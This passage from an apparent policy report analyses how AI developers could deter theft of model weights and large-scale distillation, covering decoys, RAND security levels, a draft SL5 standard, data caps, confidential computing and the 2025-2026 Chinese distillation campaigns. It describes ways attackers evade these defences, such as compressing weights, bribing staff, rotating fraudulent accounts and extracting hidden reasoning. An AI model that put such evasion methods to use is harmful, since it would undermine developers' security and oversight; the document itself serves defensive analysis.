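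To deter an attack, a warning would also have to reach the agent's operator before they decide to launch it. An agent that finds the warning halfway through might change its route, but by then its operator has already decided to attack.

### The dispute over cyber deterrence

Political scientists disagree about how much denial can achieve against computer intruders. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Joseph Nye lists denial, punishment, entanglement and norms as four ways to dissuade an attacker. Entanglement means that an attack would also hurt the attacker, as when a government sabotages a company that its own economy depends on. Norms dissuade an attacker because breaking them would damage its reputation. An AI developer has few ways to punish attackers and little control over entanglement or norms.

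Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan (2021) extend denial to active operations. They want governments to disrupt an adversary's ability to attack, instead of holding their forces in reserve and hoping the threat deters attacks. Such operations could make it harder to attack any target, but they also blur the line between denial and punishment. A company would have to leave these operations to a government, but it could share what it learned from its decoys.

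Stefan Soesanto questions whether anyone can show that cyber deterrence works. The Tularosa study does not resolve this question because its participants had no choice about whether to attack. On a real network, a company can count the attempts it detects, but most may come from automated programs that scan every computer they can reach, so a few skilled attackers could give up without noticeably changing the total.

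### When trying again is cheap

A common objection to denial in cyberspace is that attackers lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. A car thief can try only a limited number of cars in a night, but software can attack thousands of times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With 500 attempts, the chance is over 99%.

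Failed attempts can reveal how the attacker is getting in. The defender may then repair the flaw or cancel the stolen password that the attacker used, and warn other companies. If nobody else knew about the flaw, the attacker may lose a tool that it wanted to use elsewhere.

Suppose that each failed attempt has a chance d of exposing the attacker's method, and that the attacker keeps trying until it either succeeds or is exposed. Its overall chance of success is

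p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The table uses invented figures. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the stolen model is worth $5m to the attacker, and the method is worth $1m for use against other targets. The table leaves out all other costs.

| Chance that a failed attempt exposes the method (d) | Overall chance of success | Expected reward | Expected loss from exposure | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
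| 0% | 100% | $5m | $0 | $5m |
| 1% | 50% | $2.5m | $0.5m | $2m |
| 10% | 9% | $0.5m | $0.9m | −$0.4m |

In this example, the developer deters the attack if it exposes the method in more than about one in twenty failed attempts. Decoys can raise d even if they don't strengthen the real machines. All the Tularosa participants set off decoy alarms early, so a developer whose staff respond quickly to such alarms could make repeated attempts riskier for the attacker.

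The reply is strongest for attackers who depend on rare flaws or access that was hard to gain. It is much weaker for those who guess passwords, send fraudulent emails or use publicly known flaws, because they lose almost nothing when one of these methods is exposed. If AI makes new flaws easy to find, even skilled attackers will have less to lose from exposure.

### How much to reveal about a defence

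A defence can deter attackers only if they know about it, but the details may help them get around it. In the red team's four attacks, knowing that decoys existed made the team more cautious but didn't help it find them, while knowing how they worked let it avoid the alarms. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues likewise expect decoys to become less effective if the defender reveals which product it uses, where the decoys are or how it has set them up.

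Describing defences in detail can deter more attacks than a general announcement but lead to more thefts. Suppose 40 groups plan to attack a developer, each with a 10% chance of success, so the developer expects four thefts. A general announcement that it has strong defences deters 15 groups, leaving 25 attacks and 2.5 expected thefts. A detailed description deters 25 groups but raises the other 15 groups' chance of success to 20%. The developer then expects three thefts, all by groups capable or determined enough to go ahead.

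A developer that announced how much it spends on security would avoid this danger but would persuade few attackers. A government can show that it is willing to fight by making expensive preparations, but a large security budget does not show that the security works. The developer has better options, each of which changes a different expectation among attackers.

| What the developer discloses | What it can change in the attacker's mind | Main weakness |
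|---|---|---|
| That a defence exists | The chance of being caught, the effort required and whether stolen files are genuine | It is easy to claim without being true |
| The result of an independent test | The chance of success | It applies only to attackers no stronger than the testers |
| How the defence works | The chance of success, for attackers who understand the design | It may help them plan an attack |

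Disclosing only that a defence exists gives away the least. A developer could say that it has decoys on its network and that some of its apparent model weights are fakes. A thief would then have to consider that the files it stole might be worthless, at least until it could test them. The Tularosa warning was a statement of this kind and did not clearly change what participants believed, so a statement alone may not be enough. The statement would be more convincing if the developer had also reported catching intruders. Developers' published security commitments are often similarly general.

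An independent test is harder to dismiss. If a respected outside team spent three months trying to copy a developer's weights and failed, a less skilled criminal group might conclude that it would fail too. An intelligence service with more people and several years to spend would learn much less from the result. Attackers may also suspect that companies publish only the tests they pass. A developer could address this suspicion by promising in advance to publish every result, after it has had time to fix any flaws.

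Experts could find a full description of the design the most persuasive. Good encryption stays secure even if an attacker has such a description, as long as the key remains secret. Decoys and alarm settings, however, depend partly on the attacker not knowing the details. A developer could therefore publish how it encrypts its weights without revealing where it has placed its decoys.

Attackers will differ in how much they know about a developer's defences, whatever the developer publishes. A government can study technical reports and recruit former employees, while a lone intruder may never read a security announcement. Employees who run the defences already know how they work, so keeping the design secret from the public does little to deter them. The developer could still tell its staff that it uses decoys while limiting the details to a small security team.

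## Security levels for the weights of frontier models

A developer can tell attackers how strong its security is, without describing its defences, by naming a level on a scale they recognise. Security specialists have such a scale for AI from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published after interviewing 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, government and the security industry. The scale covers only the theft of weights from frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

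RAND lists 38 methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. Some are ordinary, such as cracking a password or exploiting a software flaw the company has not yet fixed. Others include training a spy to apply for a job, picking up a computer's stray radio signals and sending soldiers to seize the building. The table shows the five classes of attacker and the security level that matches each.

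| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, software that makes copying difficult |
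| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted even while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also meets the requirements of the first three. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Opinions ranged from the view that SL3 would stop any attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

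Most of the measures work by making attempts fail, but SL3 includes one explicitly meant to deter them. The company tells its employees that it monitors their use of the weights, so that anyone tempted to copy the weights expects to be caught. It may also warn employees that it will prosecute. It keeps its decoys secret, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has permission to use. Many of the experts thought decoys were ineffective, although the Tularosa participants had found them a serious obstacle.

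### Deterrence inside the feasibility scores

The experts also scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score combines the chances that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to go ahead given the cost and risk. Willingness depends partly on deterrence, but RAND did not report it separately, so a low score could mean that attackers can't use a method or that they are unwilling to.

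This example uses invented percentages instead of the five-point scale. Suppose a criminal group could exploit a rare software flaw at 25% of companies and would always try. It could also force its way into any company's office, but would take that risk only 25% of the time. Both methods have a feasibility of 25%. Better software would make the first method less feasible. The feasibility of the second depends mainly on the group's fear of the police, and could rise quickly if the model became more valuable.

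The scores help determine what each level requires. In general, a defence against an attack method appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. If criminals were able to storm a data centre but the threat of punishment always deterred them, an armed raid could score 1 for them, and SL3 would not need to include a defence against it. A company at SL3 would then be relying on the state to deter such raids without paying for that protection.

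The scores cannot show how much a company deters attackers by improving its security. They are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 protection, except where a method is aimed at a specific defence. The experts were not asked how much less willing each class of attacker would be to attack a company at SL3 or SL4.

The scores for states are also the least certain, because the experts disagreed most about the two strongest classes. RAND warns against judging a state's costs by the price of developing an attack from scratch. Intelligence agencies already have the staff and tools, so one more operation may cost them little. C in the attack inequality can therefore be low for them even when the attack is sophisticated.

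### Layers of defence

RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed. The table shows how these layers could change the attack threshold for a weak attacker, who has a 30% chance of breaking each layer, and a strong one, who has an 80% chance. Both face the expected cost of $5.5m from the earlier example.

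| Layers | Weak attacker's chance of success | Weak attacker's threshold | Strong attacker's chance of success | Strong attacker's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | $61m | 64% | $9m |
| 4 | 0.8% | $679m | 41% | $13m |
| 8 | 0.007% | $84bn | 17% | $33m |

Eight layers would deter the weak attacker from stealing almost anything, but the strong attacker would still go after a model worth $50m. The true thresholds would be higher, because each extra layer also takes time and effort to break. But real layers are rarely independent. An administrator with wide access, or a flaw in software that several layers share, could defeat more than one at once.

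### A draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing products. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker with several years, up to $1bn and the equivalent of 1,000 experts.

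The draft puts all work on the protected models on a network with no outside connections. Smaller isolated areas within this network, called weight enclaves, hold the weights and the computers that use them directly. Staff cannot write and run programs freely inside an enclave. They test and sign each program before it goes in, and the chips run only signed programs. AI models can still design and run experiments, but only elsewhere on the network.

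Every job also has one of five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at the higher levels. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present in the secure rooms, and two people must approve any critical operation on the weights.

| Measure | What it mainly changes for a thief | Does it hinder sabotage? |
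|---|---|---|
| Network with no outside connections | Lowers p, raises C | Yes |
| Enclaves that run only signed programs | Lowers p | Yes, it blocks a saboteur's software |
| Cap on outgoing data | Lowers p, raises q | Hardly, since a saboteur need not take anything out |
| Chips that keep the weights encrypted | Lowers B for stolen files | Only slightly |
| Vetting and monitoring of staff | Lowers p, raises q | Yes |
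| Two-person rules | Lowers p, raises C and q | Yes |
| Screening of incoming data | Very little | Yes, this is its main purpose |

The two-person rule shows how one measure can change several terms. Suppose an organiser offers bribes to one employee at a time. One in ten accepts, two in ten report the offer, and the rest refuse but say nothing. The organiser has a one in three chance of recruiting an accomplice before anyone reports the scheme, but only a one in nine chance of recruiting two. The second accomplice also needs a bribe, and each extra approach could expose the organiser. The rule is less effective against an organiser who lies to employees about who is paying them and why, because a report may then not lead investigators to the organiser.

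Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against a state, because a company cannot legally investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. They leave open whether developers will need government help.

The draft goes further than RAND's original framework by covering sabotage. Training data from outside first enters a separate staging area, where software looks for material designed to corrupt a model and people review anything suspicious. However, Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best current methods cannot reliably detect such material from a sophisticated attacker. A developer could therefore meet this part of the standard yet deter few capable saboteurs.

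Some protections against theft could help a saboteur. A cap on outgoing data makes it slower to copy checkpoints to another site, so the developer has to move large backups on encrypted disks under guard. RAND's version of SL5 also forbids any spare way of recovering encryption keys. This removes one way to steal the weights, but it also means that a saboteur who destroyed the keys could make every encrypted copy useless. A developer worried about both theft and sabotage has to decide which would be worse.

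### Capping the data that leaves

Capping the amount of data that can leave a data centre works because weights are large and most uses of a model don't require sending them anywhere. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever the method.

Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection of one gigabit (a billion bits) per second could copy them in about 4.4 hours. At one megabit per second, the copy would take about 185 days. RAND suggests a much stricter limit for SL4, under which the data leaving in a year might amount to 5% of the size of the weights. For this model, that is about 25 kilobits per second, so a complete copy would take 20 years.

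Copying the weights slowly gives the developer more time to notice the theft. The table assumes that the thief uses the connection's full bandwidth and has a 1% chance of being detected each day. It also shows the results if the thief can compress the weights to a tenth of their size, because RAND advises developers to allow for at least that much compression.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes | Chance of finishing undetected | Time if compressed | Chance of finishing undetected if compressed |
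|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 99.8% | 27 minutes | Almost 100% |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 16% | 18.5 days | 83% |
| 25 kilobits per second | 20 years | Almost 0% | 2 years | Less than 0.1% |

The criminal group in the earlier example had a 20% chance of success and an attack threshold of $27.5m. If that 20% is its chance of breaking in, the one-megabit cap lowers its overall chance of success to about 3%. The longer operation also gives investigators more evidence. If this raises the chance of capture from 30% to 50%, the threshold rises to about $209m. But if the group can compress the weights tenfold and its chance of capture stays at 30%, the threshold is only about $33m. A cap that looks strict can therefore deter very few attackers if the developer underestimates how far the weights can be compressed.

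A thief could try to hide by using only a tenth of the connection, but a full copy at one megabit per second would then take five years. Bribing someone to carry out a disk would be much faster, so the cap may lead thieves to target staff instead of the network. This is one reason the draft combines the cap with vetting and two-person rules.

The cap also limits honest users. One megabit per second carries about 20,000 words of uncompressed text each second, and 25 kilobits carries about 500, which is far too little for a popular public service. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

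Better compression could ease the problem, because text usually compresses more than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable model send only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests letting a message leave the network only if it answers an incoming request. A thief inside the network would then need an accomplice outside to start sending data.

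Thiergart and colleagues do not say how low the cap should be, because that depends on the size of the model and the attacker. A cap also works only while models are much larger than the ordinary traffic that has to leave. If a small model became dangerous enough to protect, an attacker might be able to hide its weights in that traffic and get them out within hours. A cap does not prevent distillation either, because distillation uses the model's answers rather than its weights.

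### Weights that only approved chips can read

Confidential computing is the closest equivalent to a phone lock. It keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. The weights arrive at the chip encrypted. The chip checks that it is running an approved program, decrypts the weights internally and releases only the model's answer. RAND recommends that the decryption key never leave the protected hardware, so that even an administrator who controls the rest of the computer cannot read the weights.

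Encryption could deter the theft of weights better than a phone's lock deters the theft of phones, because a thief can sell a locked phone for parts, while encrypted weights have no useful parts. B for the files alone would be close to zero. But thieves would then try to steal the key, as phone thieves tried to steal passwords. A thief might also keep the encrypted files and hope to decrypt them later.

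Present hardware falls short of this. Thiergart and colleagues describe three gaps:

- On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on the computer's main processor. A flaw there could expose weights that the AI chip should be able to protect by itself.
- Chip makers do not claim to protect against someone who physically attacks the hardware, for example by probing a chip while it holds decrypted weights.
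- Current chips cannot stop a thief from combining several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone.

Researchers have proposed closing the last gap by having the chip accept operations only in an approved order, or by merging operations into larger blocks that engineers have checked for leaks. The draft also calls for chips that detect tampering and may erase their secrets in response. Designers have to include such features before a chip goes into production, so developers need to ask for them years in advance.

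The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth among their priorities and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. In early 2025, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the available features could not yet handle full-size models and that nobody had tested them enough to rely on them against serious attackers. Until that changes, a developer that claimed thieves could not read its weights would be partly bluffing, and the best-informed attackers would probably know.

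### What a stolen model saves the thief

A thief gains only what the stolen model is worth beyond the next best way of getting a similar one. If a rival company could train an equally good model for $200m, stealing one saves it $200m plus whatever it would lose by waiting. If it could download a slightly worse model for free, the theft is worth only the difference in quality. The reward therefore has an upper limit:

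B ≤ K + D + G

K is the cost of the nearest substitute, D is the loss from waiting for it, and G is the value of any remaining gap in quality. If B already allows for the substitute in this way, the attacker shouldn't count it again as an alternative to the attack (V).

K tends to fall quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. RAND cites an estimate of nearly $200m for training Google's Gemini Ultra. At that rate, training a model to the same performance would cost about $71m a year later and $25m after two years. The trend may have changed since 2023. A newcomer would also have to spend more than these figures, which leave out staff, data and failed experiments.

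Rapid AI progress also makes the bandwidth cap more useful. During the 185 days a slow copy would take, the computing needed to build an equal model from scratch would fall by about 41%, so the thief would end up with an older model and face more competitors.

A substitute limits the reward more for some attackers than for others. A criminal who wants a model without safety restrictions may be satisfied with one that anyone can download. A leading rival may only have to wait a short time, since Brundage thought in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. K is much higher for a government that has enough chips to run a model but too few to train one. An attacker may have no substitute at all if it wants a model trained on secret data, or wants to find the weaknesses of the model its enemy uses.

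The limit would also rise if being a few months ahead became much more valuable. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company could use its lead to get further ahead, so D might be enormous for a rival government even if an equally good model were due within the year.

Attackers can also steal the knowledge needed to build a substitute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the five levels to what they call algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that make models better. They identify 44 ways to steal these insights, and the experts they consulted thought that even weak attackers could obtain them through people. An employee can remember an insight and explain it in a conversation, so a bandwidth cap is almost useless. If a developer protects its weights much better than its methods, a thief with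 enough computers may take the methods instead.

### What developers have promised

By 2024 several AI companies had published policies that match a model's capabilities to safety measures, including security. RAND found that these policies often named the attackers a model should be safe from but did not yet include concrete plans for stopping them. Some developers have since promised to protect weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3. This promise does not cover the intelligence services that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. According to Brundage, some companies admitted in early 2025 that they could not yet keep out sophisticated states but were working towards it, while others did not aim to.

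Some developers show signs of working beyond SL3. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic limits the data leaving its systems. RAND requires the strictest form of this measure only at SL4. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to the SL5 draft, although Thiergart and colleagues say contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

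A public commitment to SL3 may deter a criminal group, which learns that the developer has prepared for it, but encourage an intelligence service, which learns that the developer has not. If the service had overestimated the developer's defences, the announcement would raise its estimate of p. The developer could avoid this by saying that SL3 is its minimum and refusing to discuss anything stronger.

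To be deterred, attackers also have to believe a developer's claims about its security. The SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief certify its secure buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much assurance this provides. Outside tests would be more convincing, and RAND already asks for them at SL3, where an elite external team attacks the system with access to its design and an employee's login.

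### The record of theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and there does not seem to have been one since. However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a language model from Meta that leaked online in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in early 2024. Anyone who legitimately holds a copy of the weights can leak them without a break-in, which may be why the *International AI Safety Report* did not count these cases as thefts.

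The absence of confirmed thefts is especially weak evidence that states have not stolen models. Skilled intruders often remain undiscovered for years, so a theft in 2025 might not be discovered until much later. A government that stole a model for its own use would also have good reason to keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the operations they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

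Even if no thefts occurred, security might not be the reason. When companies are only months apart and some models are free, many potential thieves have little to gain, so B may have been too low to justify an attack regardless of p. If so, thefts could begin as soon as one developer gets far ahead, even if its security doesn't change.

### Can anyone keep a state out?

Brundage, partly as a joke, calls people "security doomers" if they think developers cannot stop a sophisticated state from stealing their models, or could do so only by slowing research too much. He takes the view seriously. A state can try many routes and needs only one to work. The United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's heavily protected uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and Chinese hackers stole millions of American security clearance applications.

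He replies that weights are unusually well suited to being defended because they are large, almost nobody needs to handle them directly, and a developer can limit what passes through the cables while still letting people use the model. He compares them to the most important private keys on the internet, which companies routinely keep safe even though they would be worth billions to a thief. He does not expect developers to protect most of their research ideas, and he wants this level of security only for some models.

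The comparison between model weights and cryptographic keys is only partly convincing. A key is small and can stay in a single device built to guard it, while the weights of a popular model must sit in the memory of many chips in constant use. Confidential computing would make the comparison closer if it works at full scale, which is still uncertain. Brundage says he has not seen an argument that protecting weights is impossible, but nobody has yet shown that they can be protected against a determined state.

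A developer can deter a state without perfect security. Brundage thinks developers could make stealing a model much more expensive than building one. Suppose a state would have to spend $1bn on an attack with a 50% chance of success. It would spend an average of $2bn for each model it stole, so if it could train an equally good one for $1.5bn without much delay, building its own would be the better choice. If the state already had the staff and tools, and the attack cost only another $50m, the average would fall to $100m and theft would be much cheaper than training.

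Making an attack that expensive for a state may cost more than a company can afford alone. Brundage accepts that no company could tolerate measures that halved the speed of its research while its competitors carried on as before. He wants governments to help pay for better chips and for security software that any developer could use.

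## Large-scale copying of closed models through their outputs

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private and lets customers use it only over the internet. Guarding the weights does not prevent distillation, because a copier can pose as a customer and train another model on the closed model's answers. This usually breaks the developer's terms of use.

### What a copier can and cannot obtain

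A copier chooses a skill, such as writing software, and prepares thousands of prompts that call for it. It sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, discards the poor answers and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. It can reuse the answers as often as it likes without paying for them again. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train an Alibaba model further.

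The teacher can also grade the student's work or create tasks for it to practise. The intermediate reasoning steps that the teacher generates before its answer are especially valuable. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, these steps can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the copier still needs computing power and a good model of its own. Developers first build a model's basic abilities (pretraining) and then refine how it performs particular tasks (post-training). In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that defences against distillation mainly affect post-training. A copied model may learn the original's skills without its safeguards, so it may help with attacks that the original would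 refuse to assist.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Yusuf Mahmood told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that the first highly publicised case of such copying came in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies against Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The companies together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer.

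| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

Many of the prompts looked harmless individually, but Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched information from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff.

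In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. He said the copying let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further on 8 September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the "critical core" of how they develop models. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The table shows some of their allegations, and part of the Z.AI entry comes from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier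 AI Models* (2026).

| Company | Period | Abilities copied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Reasoning, legal tasks, writing |
| Moonshot | From mid-2025 | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service, image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding, tasks for AI agents |
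| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Reasoning |

Some copiers also tried to extract the reasoning that developers hide from customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such attempt in July 2026. OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and stopped it by 28 July. OpenAI linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but did not know whether a single actor was behind the whole campaign. It did not say how many requests succeeded.

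### How much did the copying contribute?

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Its embassy called the White House's claims in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September the Ministry of Commerce said that the agencies' warning lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Moonshot had earlier denied that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credited them to changes in the model's architecture.

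Public evidence shows more clearly who sent the requests than what they gained from them. Large corporate customers can send huge numbers of requests too, so volume alone does not prove copying. Even when a developer identifies a copier, it cannot see how much of the output the copier used for training, or how good the copier's model would have been without it.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and another model, V3. But GPT-5 cannot have helped to train the original R1, which came out in early 2025, because OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. The list may include models copied to train later versions.

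SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed the copying. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6m misleading because it omits the copied data, but they offer no independent estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports to China.

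The best sign that copying mattered is a delay at Z.AI after copying became harder. The company missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. A single anonymous source familiar with the matter attributed part of the delay to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to the Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That same month, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model, and said that a new design let it match models about three or four times its size. Copying probably helped Z.AI's post-training, but it was not the company's only way to make progress.

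### What each defence changes

Copying can partly succeed, because a copier who collects only half the answers it wanted can still train on them, whereas half of a model's weights would be of little use to a thief. The Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 answers. In the attack inequality, pB therefore stands for the average value of what the copier collects.

Regional blocks are meant to make copying more expensive. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so copiers buy it through intermediaries that run networks of fraudulent accounts. Some intermediaries charge much less than the official price, according to SecureWorld. A regional block therefore makes access less convenient but not necessarily more expensive.

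Identity checks raise C by making each account harder to open. Anthropic has tightened these checks for educational, security-research and start-up accounts, the types that fraudsters used most. Detecting coordinated accounts reduces the material the copier can collect and also raises C, because the copier has to replace the accounts it loses.

The campaigns against Claude averaged about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, a copier needs about 20,000 accounts for 13 million exchanges. If each account costs $50 to set up (an invented figure), the total is about $1m. If checks doubled the cost per account and detection closed accounts ten times sooner, the total would rise to about $20m. That might deter a small company, but a large one could still find copying cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. The reward for copying may also be growing. CNAS (2026), a Washington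 think tank, argues that copied abilities will matter more as AI systems begin to speed up the development of their successors.

Hiding a model's reasoning seems to remove some of the value of copying it but leaves plenty. OpenAI tested this by training two copies of the same student model on coding and defensive security tasks. One saw the teacher model's exact reasoning, and the other saw what an ordinary customer sees, including a summary of the reasoning. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the first student usually did better after initial training. After further training, it was ahead only when both students could use the most computing power tested, and the other did better when they had less.

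Developers also have to prevent attackers from extracting models' hidden reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates held for real copiers, each success would take about 270 times as many attempts. In July 2026, researchers testing several developers' models found a flaw that exposed hidden reasoning, and their attacks stopped working after they reported it to the companies.

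Altering outputs also lowers B. The agencies advise developers who suspect copying to change their models' answers subtly, to "attenuate the payoffs". The answers might contain less detailed reasoning or vary in style. Developers would not tell the suspects, who could otherwise switch to another account. This resembles the hidden car trackers, because a copier that knows about the practice but cannot tell which answers are affected has to doubt them all. However, the agencies say some copiers already check the quality of answers for signs of such changes.

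This defence can also harm honest customers. If a developer wrongly suspected 0.1% of ten million accounts, 10,000 customers would receive worse answers without knowing it. Heavy users might lose confidence in a developer that followed the agencies' advice, even if the developer never altered their answers.

### What the copiers did next

Copiers and their intermediaries had prepared for bans. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. One intermediary ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. The agencies report that some copiers' software switched routes automatically when a developer blocked one. Chinese researchers have also studied how to make distillation harder to detect, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*.

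Moonshot began its campaign against Claude with a broad range of tasks, then focused more on reconstructing the model's reasoning. More recently, it seems to have turned to Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report. If this is right, OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences shifted some copying to Google's and Meta's models. The defences may still have helped overall if Moonshot preferred the models it could no longer copy easily.

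Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to it. MiniMax was following the best available model rather than avoiding a defence, but a developer that saw only a fall in copying of its older model could easily mistake the move for deterrence.

### Guarded weights or cheap answers?

Copying might be a result of displacement. If developers had left their weights unprotected, rivals might have stolen the files instead of collecting millions of answers. The timing does not support this explanation very well, because the agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to late 2024, whereas TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* describes OpenAI tightening its internal security after DeepSeek had released its model. But OpenAI already had some protection before then, so displacement remains possible.

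The agencies list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot copied. Anyone can download that model's weights, so a lack of access to them cannot explain why Moonshot copied its answers.

A simpler explanation is that copying a model this way is cheap. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced an answer of 2,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process), at $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $390,000. Even a bill ten times higher would be small beside the nearly $200m that RAND cites for training Google's Gemini Ultra.

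An invented example shows when protecting a model's weights would lead a rival to copy its answers instead. In this example, the rival values a complete copy of the model at $200m. Trying to steal the weights costs $8m, including the expected penalty. Copying answers costs $5m and usually provides 20% of the model's value.

| Situation | Average profit from theft | Profit from copying answers | Better choice |
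|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of stealing the weights | $2m | $35m | Copying |
| 15% chance of stealing the weights | $22m | $35m | Copying |
| 25% chance of stealing the weights | $42m | $35m | Theft |
| 5% chance, and answers provide only 3% of the value | $2m | $1m | Theft |

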